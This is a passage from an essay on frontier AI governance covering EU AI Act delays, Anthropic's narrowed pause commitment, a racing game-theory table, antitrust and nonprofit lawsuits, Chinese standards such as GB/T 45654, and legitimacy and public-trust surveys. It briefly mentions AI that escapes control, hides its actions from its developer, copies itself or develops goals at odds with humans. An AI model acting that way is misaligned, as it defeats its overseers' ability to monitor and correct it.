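Legislators can also postpone rules they have already passed. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the Act's duties for some high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for others from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Part of the delay came from slow drafting, which also affected GB/T 45654. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to use.

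An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed duties for AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. It did not postpone Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The amendment also added a ban on apps that "undress" people in photographs, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. The postponement showed that EU lawmakers can delay a statutory duty by more than a year before it applies. Companies that had prepared early for the old deadline gained little, and they may be less eager to prepare early for the next one.

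### Anthropic's promise to pause

The direction of a revision matters more than its speed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 framework's general promise to pause with a narrower commitment to delay, which applies only in certain competitive situations.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its framework was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

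This argument is plausible if the other companies would continue. But every leading developer can make it, because each can regard itself as more responsible than its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework already included a similar provision. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than that developer. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

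METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect" if Anthropic gave up binary thresholds, Zhang and colleagues report. This concern is serious because small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new model carries 20 percent more risk than the one before. Staff who compare it with its predecessor would see a modest increase and approve the release. After ten releases, the risk would be about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), although nobody had approved a sixfold increase. A fixed threshold at, say, three times the original risk would have stopped the seventh release.

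In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company is going to break has little value, and withdrawing it openly was more honest than keeping it on paper and finding excuses later. But a public promise to pause was useful even if Anthropic doubted it could follow through, because employees and critics could hold the company to it. They now have to argue about whether Anthropic has a clear lead, which is much harder to establish than whether it has stopped training a model.

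### Why companies do not slow down alone

Anthropic's reasoning describes a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two equal developers are racing, and each counts every percentage point of catastrophic risk as a $1 billion loss.

| | Risk | Result for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10% | −$10 billion each |
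| One pauses | 8% | −$13 billion for the one that pauses, −$3 billion for the other |
| Both pause | 4% | −$4 billion each |

The middle row assumes the developer that pauses loses $5 billion in business to its rival. If the rival continues, a developer does better by continuing too (−10 instead of −13). If the rival pauses, it still does better by continuing (−3 instead of −4). So both continue and lose $10 billion each, although both would prefer the last row.

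A rule that applies to both developers can solve this problem where good intentions alone do not. In this example, a law requiring a pause would need a penalty of more than $3 billion to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. SB 53 does not require a pause, and its maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation.

*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help pace the AI race. On September 12, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. According to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Elon Musk agreed within hours and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman,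 said his company would take similar steps.

Global Times concludes that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance, and points out that their companies were still expanding their computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. This is fair evidence that the companies had not slowed down yet. It doesn't show that they were insincere, because a company stuck in the first row of the table would act the same way while asking for a common rule.

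### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Musk's Grok models. The plaintiffs claim that the executives' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. A company may decide on its own to release models more slowly, but if four companies agree to do so, their customers get worse products than competition would have given them, and the companies may save money at the customers' expense. The plaintiffs still have to show that an agreement existed. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one, particularly when their companies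 kept building.

But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company lawyer who reads it will probably advise the CEO to say less about what competitors should do and to avoid meetings about common release schedules. Slowing down alone carries the least legal risk for a company, but it also hurts the company most in the example above.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. That is true of much of it, since companies can share test methods or warn each other about jailbreaks without agreeing to slow down. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance could make talks about safeguards less legally risky, but companies would probably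 need a law to make an agreement to delay models safe.

### Whether a state escapes the pressure

A government that writes the rules doesn't have to worry about losing customers to a rival, but China's government has large interests of its own in AI. Angela Zhang points out that it sets AI policy and regulates AI companies while also investing in them, supplying them with data, and buying their products, such as facial recognition systems. She argues that it therefore lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation, and that American export controls and a weak economy have made it even less willing to regulate strictly.

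China's policy on AI agents is a current example of these mixed interests. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the government's "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Meanwhile, TC260 is writing security standards for agents. A strict standard would make the adoption target harder to reach, and officials who miss the target may face consequences sooner than officials who approve a weak standard.

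Lee sorts Chinese agencies into those that lean toward control, mainly the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, and those that lean toward speed, mainly the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission. Lee admits that the division is rough. For example, the MIIT helped issue the labeling rules, and the development commission announced the planned safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

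Zhang's argument needs some qualification. She wrote in early 2024 that the rules on generative AI offered the public little protection, but the CAC has since made companies revise their models repeatedly before accepting a filing. The government also seriously damaged Chinese technology companies in a crackdown from 2020 to 2022. Her explanation covers this too, because she thinks officials tolerate harms such as job losses and discrimination as long as they do not threaten social and political stability. If she is right, regulators will be strict about political content and lenient about most other things, which fits GB/T 45654 well.

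China will probably adopt binding rules on catastrophic risks once its leaders see those risks as a threat to stability, and some leaders appear to see them that way already. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen began with faked videos and automated accounts that could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

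In mid-November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan as saying this was the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for a slowdown either, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

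Waiting until leaders feel threatened is dangerous when the harm may come all at once. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarizes her concern that by the time top policymakers see the full effects, it could be too late to reverse them. Local officials and companies rewarded for fast growth have little reason to report bad news to top policymakers early.

According to a July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how confident leaders were in China's technology and how well the economy was doing. In 2025, these two factors pointed in opposite directions for the first time, because DeepSeek's success had restored leaders' confidence while the economy remained weak. This makes the next revision harder to predict. It also means that a bad economic year can put pressure on China to loosen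 its safety rules, much as a fast competitor puts pressure on a company to loosen its framework.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposal

In an essay, Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To Beijing, the proposal must have looked like a request that China stay behind.

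China responded officially on September 14, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about self-accelerating AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, 2026, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*).

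So a government that writes standards still faces pressure to race. If two governments replace the two developers in the earlier table, each still does better by continuing, and no higher authority can fine them. The U.S. government was no more eager for restraint than China's. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

### Binding all domestic rivals together

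A state has one advantage over a company in that it can bind all its domestic developers at once. If the CAC required every provider to delay models above some threshold, Alibaba would not lose Chinese customers to DeepSeek by obeying. The companies would not need an agreement among themselves, so nobody could sue them for making one.

Many Chinese officials seem confident in this power. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might shut down an AI system that escaped control, impose an internet blackout and detain those responsible. These measures could work against a service running in a Chinese data center if somebody noticed in time, but they would do little about a model whose weights people abroad had already downloaded, or one that had hidden its actions from its developer.

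This advantage also isn't specific to China. Congress could require every American developer to meet the same threshold, and the EU can already order a provider to reduce a serious risk. American companies compete without a common rule because legislators have not passed one. The legal tools are more readily available in China, but the CAC has so far used them to regulate content.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can bind the other country's companies, so they would need an agreement for both to slow down. When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Lee, but not to slow anything down. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting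 added little detail. Opening an incident channel doesn't put either side behind the other, which is probably why it was the easiest thing to agree on.

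## Who has a say in the rules

Trump and Xi negotiated their incident channel as heads of state, but nobody elected the OpenAI and Anthropic executives who decide how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Chinese voters didn't choose the leaders of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in a competitive election either. Most people who could die in a catastrophe have no part in writing the state or company rules.

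### Three tests of legitimacy

Political scientists often use three tests to judge whether people have good reason to accept rules that others made for them. Scharpf (1998) derives two of them in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* from Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". The input test requires binding decisions to come from the preferences of the people they bind. The output test requires the decisions to serve the common interest and solve problems that people can't solve alone. It also requires safeguards against the abuse of power, usually individual rights and independent courts.

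Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a test she calls "throughput", which concerns the quality of the procedure between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, divide throughput into accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. To be accountable, decision-makers have to explain and discuss what they did, and face possible sanctions for misconduct.

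Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, and vice versa. Schmidt and Wood point out that a good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, though a bad one can discredit both. Publishing every test result therefore doesn't give a developer a public mandate.

It seems fair to hold companies to Scharpf's tests too, although he had governments in mind and a company can't order the public to obey its safety framework. The framework helps determine how much risk people outside the company have to bear, and they can't opt out of a risk such as an epidemic.

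### The public and company frameworks

Company frameworks do worst on input. Executives and boards adopt them, and their companies earn money when a model launches.

Developers have occasionally consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025, OpenAI asked a similar number of people in various countries to judge model answers and then changed parts of its written rules for model behavior.

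Both exercises were about how a chatbot should talk to its users, and neither asked people how large a risk of mass death would justify stopping a training run. A public mandate matters most for the part of a framework that sets how much risk is acceptable. Companies could reasonably reply that the public can't judge a laboratory protocol, but deciding on an acceptable level of risk takes no training in biology.

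Company frameworks are more open to scrutiny than to outside input. Outsiders can read them, journalists can criticize them, and staff can resign in protest or sign open letters. Under SB 53, a large developer also has to publicly justify material changes to its framework, but it doesn't have to invite objections beforehand or answer them afterwards.

### Lobbying over SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Americans have a more formal say through their legislatures. California's expert group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and took comments before finishing it in June. Lawmakers in both states debated their bills in public, and anyone could follow the amendments.

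Developers and investors used the same channels with far more money. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

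Both laws became weaker before they were final. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90%, the same reduction California made. It is hard to believe that the lobbying money had no effect, but the cuts don't prove that lobbying caused them, since Hochul gave other reasons for wanting changes and the companies disagreed among themselves.

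Companies can legitimately lobby, since they have to follow the rules and know things about their models that legislators need to hear. But the people who might die in a catastrophe are scattered and have no lobbying budget, while a few companies have a great deal to gain from a small change in wording.

Voters can correct some of this. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats stressed the need to regulate AI after winning back control of Congress in November 2026. But elections are an imprecise way to influence AI policy, because hardly anyone votes on that issue alone.

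### The nonprofits' suit

Americans who lose in the legislature can try the courts. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five leading developers in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs object to companies writing their own rules, arguing in their complaint that no industry is "granted the right to self-regulate" such dangerous products, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

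The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They rely on past incidents and on the companies' own warnings. For example, they could cite Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such a statement from a CEO makes it hard for the company to dismiss the danger as fantasy.

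The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove their own injury. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. They probably included this claim because private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. That requirement makes the law poorly suited to the risk of a future catastrophe, which everyone shares.

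In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his argument that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any policy should apply to the whole industry.

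These suits give critics a say, and a company has to answer them in court. But they are an odd way to make policy. If the nonprofits won, one judge would decide a question for the whole world based on the arguments of a few organizations that, like the companies, nobody elected. The best justification for the suits is that legislators have so far left the question to the companies.

A Chinese nonprofit could not easily bring such a case. Prosecutors and a few officially recognized associations bring most public-interest suits in China, and courts there can't strike down a CAC measure.

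### Public comment in China

Chinese regulators ask for public comments. The CAC gave people about a month to respond to its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the draft of GB/T 45654 was open for comment for about two months from May 2024.

The drafts also change, sometimes a lot. In the 2023 draft, the CAC wanted providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final Interim Measures made three changes that helped developers: providers only have to take effective steps to improve the data, the three-month deadline is gone, and the CAC added the explicit exemption for organizations that don't serve the mainland public.

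Other drafts became stricter, including the rule on AI ethics committees and parts of GB/T 45654. So the comment period has some effect, or at least something changes officials' minds between the draft and the final version.

It is much harder to find out who persuaded them. The CAC doesn't normally publish the comments it receives with a reply to each. TC260 didn't explain in GB/T 45654 why it dropped its earlier paragraph on biological weapons and self-copying AI. A company may have objected, or the drafters may have thought a warning without a test didn't belong in a standard. This is a serious failing on the throughput test, because outsiders can't contest reasons they haven't been given.

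The list of drafters for GB/T 45654 gives some idea of who has a say. In CSET's translation, it credits 41 organizations: 23 companies, 12 universities and research institutes, and 6 state bodies, one of them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None represents consumers, patients, parents or workers. Some of the academics bring independent views. For example, Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed as an individual drafter, has also led work on a scholars' proposal for an AI law.

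Chinese experts often argue in public that a rule is vague, costly or premature. They have much less room to argue that the Party shouldn't define what a chatbot may say about politics. No opposition party can take up that argument and no independent court can hear it, so criticism improves the technical parts of a standard more than its aims.

### What "safety" covers in GB/T 45654

GB/T 45654 contains rules that users almost anywhere would welcome. Providers must:

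- offer a way to complain, and set a time limit for dealing with complaints
- let users easily stop the company from training on what they type, for example in no more than four clicks
- get people's consent before training on their personal information
- let guardians limit how long minors use a service suitable for them
- add protection suited to the risk in fields such as medicine and psychological counseling

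SB 53 has nothing comparable, because it deals only with catastrophes.

The first of the standard's 31 risks is inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the second includes harming the national image. The label "unsafe" could apply both to an answer that encourages a depressed teenager to stop eating and to one that praises Taiwan's democracy.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translating it into English hides part of the problem. The drafters' own English title uses "security", while CSET mostly writes "safety" because it thinks the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. That reading fits a wrong medical answer well but incitement to subversion badly, since the danger there is to a government and comes from what people might do with an idea.

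China Media Project argues that the standard protects users but puts the regime's political security first. In the sample questions sold with it, academic research or public art can count as a form of terrorism and extremism, and negative international opinion of China can count as a national security risk. The group adds that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the 2024 safety commitments also contributed to these standards. It therefore doubts that those companies use "safety" in the sense Western readers assume.

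Matt Sheehan, by contrast, has argued that Chinese policy documents increasingly use the word to cover the dangers that worry foreign researchers as well. Sheehan is probably right about the AI Safety Governance Framework, and China Media Project is probably right about GB/T 45654. It would be a mistake to treat a high score under the standard as evidence about the dangers in the framework.

Using "safety" to cover both political content and dangerous capabilities causes practical problems. A Chinese company can truthfully tell a foreign customer that its model passed a national safety assessment, and the customer may assume that reviewers tested whether the model could help make weapons when they were checking what it says about Taiwan. Negotiators could sign a statement on "AI safety" and later disagree about what they had promised. Naming the specific danger, such as help with biological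 weapons or agents that copy themselves, would avoid most of this confusion.

Putting censorship and protection from suicide advice under one heading also makes oversight harder to criticize, because someone who objects to the censorship can look like an opponent of safety. China Media Project goes further and cites the view that AI which helps authoritarian governments manipulate information is a catastrophic risk. On that view, part of the Chinese standard adds to the danger. This uses "catastrophic risk" to cover much more than mass casualties, but it is a fair reason not to assume that stricter AI rules always make people safer.

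### The best case for each approach

Defenders of the Chinese system argue that a mandate can come from sources other than elections. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang contrasts systems in which people choose representatives with systems in which leaders go out to learn what people need and respond. He thinks the second kind can represent people better. A 2021 State Council white paper argues that people who matter only on voting day do not live in a true democracy.

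Applied to AI, this argument is mainly about results. The Chinese state doesn't sell most of the chatbots it regulates, it can override a company that lobbies against a rule, and it has given ordinary users protections that many Americans lack. A one-party state can also act on a new danger without first going through an election campaign.

The argument depends on leaders learning what people need, even when the news is bad, and censorship makes that harder. The argument also leaves out the protective side of Scharpf's output test. When a filter blocks questions about preserving Uyghur culture, the people it harms can't vote out the officials responsible or ask an independent court to remove it. The Chinese system also hasn't yet produced the binding rules on catastrophic risk that its supporters would need to cite.

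OpenAI has no popular mandate, so the better defense of company-written frameworks is that society can overrule the companies. Legislators made frameworks compulsory about two years after the first one appeared. Reporters, nonprofits and prosecutors exposed failures that the companies would have preferred to handle quietly.

This kind of correction works well for mistakes a society can survive. It usually starts after something has gone wrong, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. To prevent an engineered pandemic, people would need a say before the model is released, but in the United States the company still decides at that point.

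### Surveys of public trust

Chinese respondents are much more satisfied with existing AI rules than respondents overall. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 69 percent of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient. Across all 47 countries in the same study, 43 percent thought current regulation adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

However, only 49 percent of the Chinese respondents knew of any AI rules or policies in their country. So at least a fifth of the sample must have considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing what they were. Respondents also expected an independent regulator to play a part alongside government and industry, but the CAC is not independent of the Party.

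Some respondents may not have answered frankly. In experiments published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did when the method hid individual answers. A question about AI safeguards is less sensitive, so the distortion is probably smaller. The KPMG study was also conducted online, and online surveys in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people.

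Americans are far less trusting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these and other results:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | Trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly | United States 31%, average 54% |
| Pew, 2025 | Trust the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | Americans: 44% trust, 47% distrust |
| CHIP50, 2025 | Expect federal regulation to go too far, or not far enough | Americans: 27% too far, 41% not far enough |

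The American figure in the Ipsos survey was the lowest of any country listed, but the list does not include China, so the survey can't be used to compare the two countries directly.

Measured distrust was higher by February 2026, either because distrust had grown or because the question drew out more of it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to use it responsibly. Neither government nor company rules have a strong claim to public support on these numbers, though a developer could cite them as a reason to leave the rules to companies. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* concludes that people want regulation but don't trust companies or governments to manage it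 alone.

Party loyalty also affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans about government regulation of AI, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about who was president.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports the only parallel surveys covered here, from the United States and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most to govern AI globally, technology companies less, and the rival government least. These rankings are relative, so Americans may distrust their own government and still prefer it to China's government or to technology companies.

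The public's trust in a system is weak evidence that the system deserves it. People can be content with rules that omit a danger they have never heard of, and Americans may be suspicious partly because their press reports so many failures.

### People in other countries

Nearly three-quarters of the world's people live outside China, the United States and the EU. If someone used an American or Chinese model to start an epidemic, the disease could reach Kenya within days. Yet Kenyans can't vote in California, have no seat on TC260 and hold no shares that would give them a say in Anthropic's thresholds. Most Americans can't vote in California either, since only about one in nine lives there.

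Scharpf describes this as a loss of congruence between those who govern and those affected by their decisions. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for them. The mismatch is worse with frontier AI because the harm could be permanent and a country can't protect itself by banning the model at home.

People elsewhere also benefit from the models. Open weights give a Kenyan start-up a powerful system almost for free, but Kenyans have no say in a decision made in Beijing or San Francisco to release or withhold them. A fair procedure would have to include their views on both the benefits and the risk.

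In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, according to Stanford HAI. The EU's process for drafting its Code of Practice was also more open than most, with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. But EU officials answer to Europeans, and their power over a company depends on whether it wants to sell in Europe.

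China claims to speak for a wider group. A commentary in China Daily presents AI as a global public good and contrasts what it calls China's inclusive approach with American plans to win a race. The World AI Cooperation Organization could give some poorer countries a forum. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, interprets the rival plans of July 2025 as a contest for legitimacy. If he is right, the useful test of China's claim is whether foreign members can change a Chinese rule on dangerous models. So far, none has publicly done so.

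A world body could in theory restore the congruence that Scharpf describes. But he warns that people accept being outvoted only if they feel they belong to the same community as the majority, and neither Americans nor Chinese would let other countries outvote them on AI. Deciding by consensus avoids that problem but lets any government block a decision.

Smaller steps are more realistic. Developers could ask people in several countries how much catastrophic risk they would accept, and TC260 could publish foreign comments on its drafts, along with its replies. Governments could also let more foreign institutes test models before release. British evaluators helped assess Kimi K3, but they had no power to delay its release.
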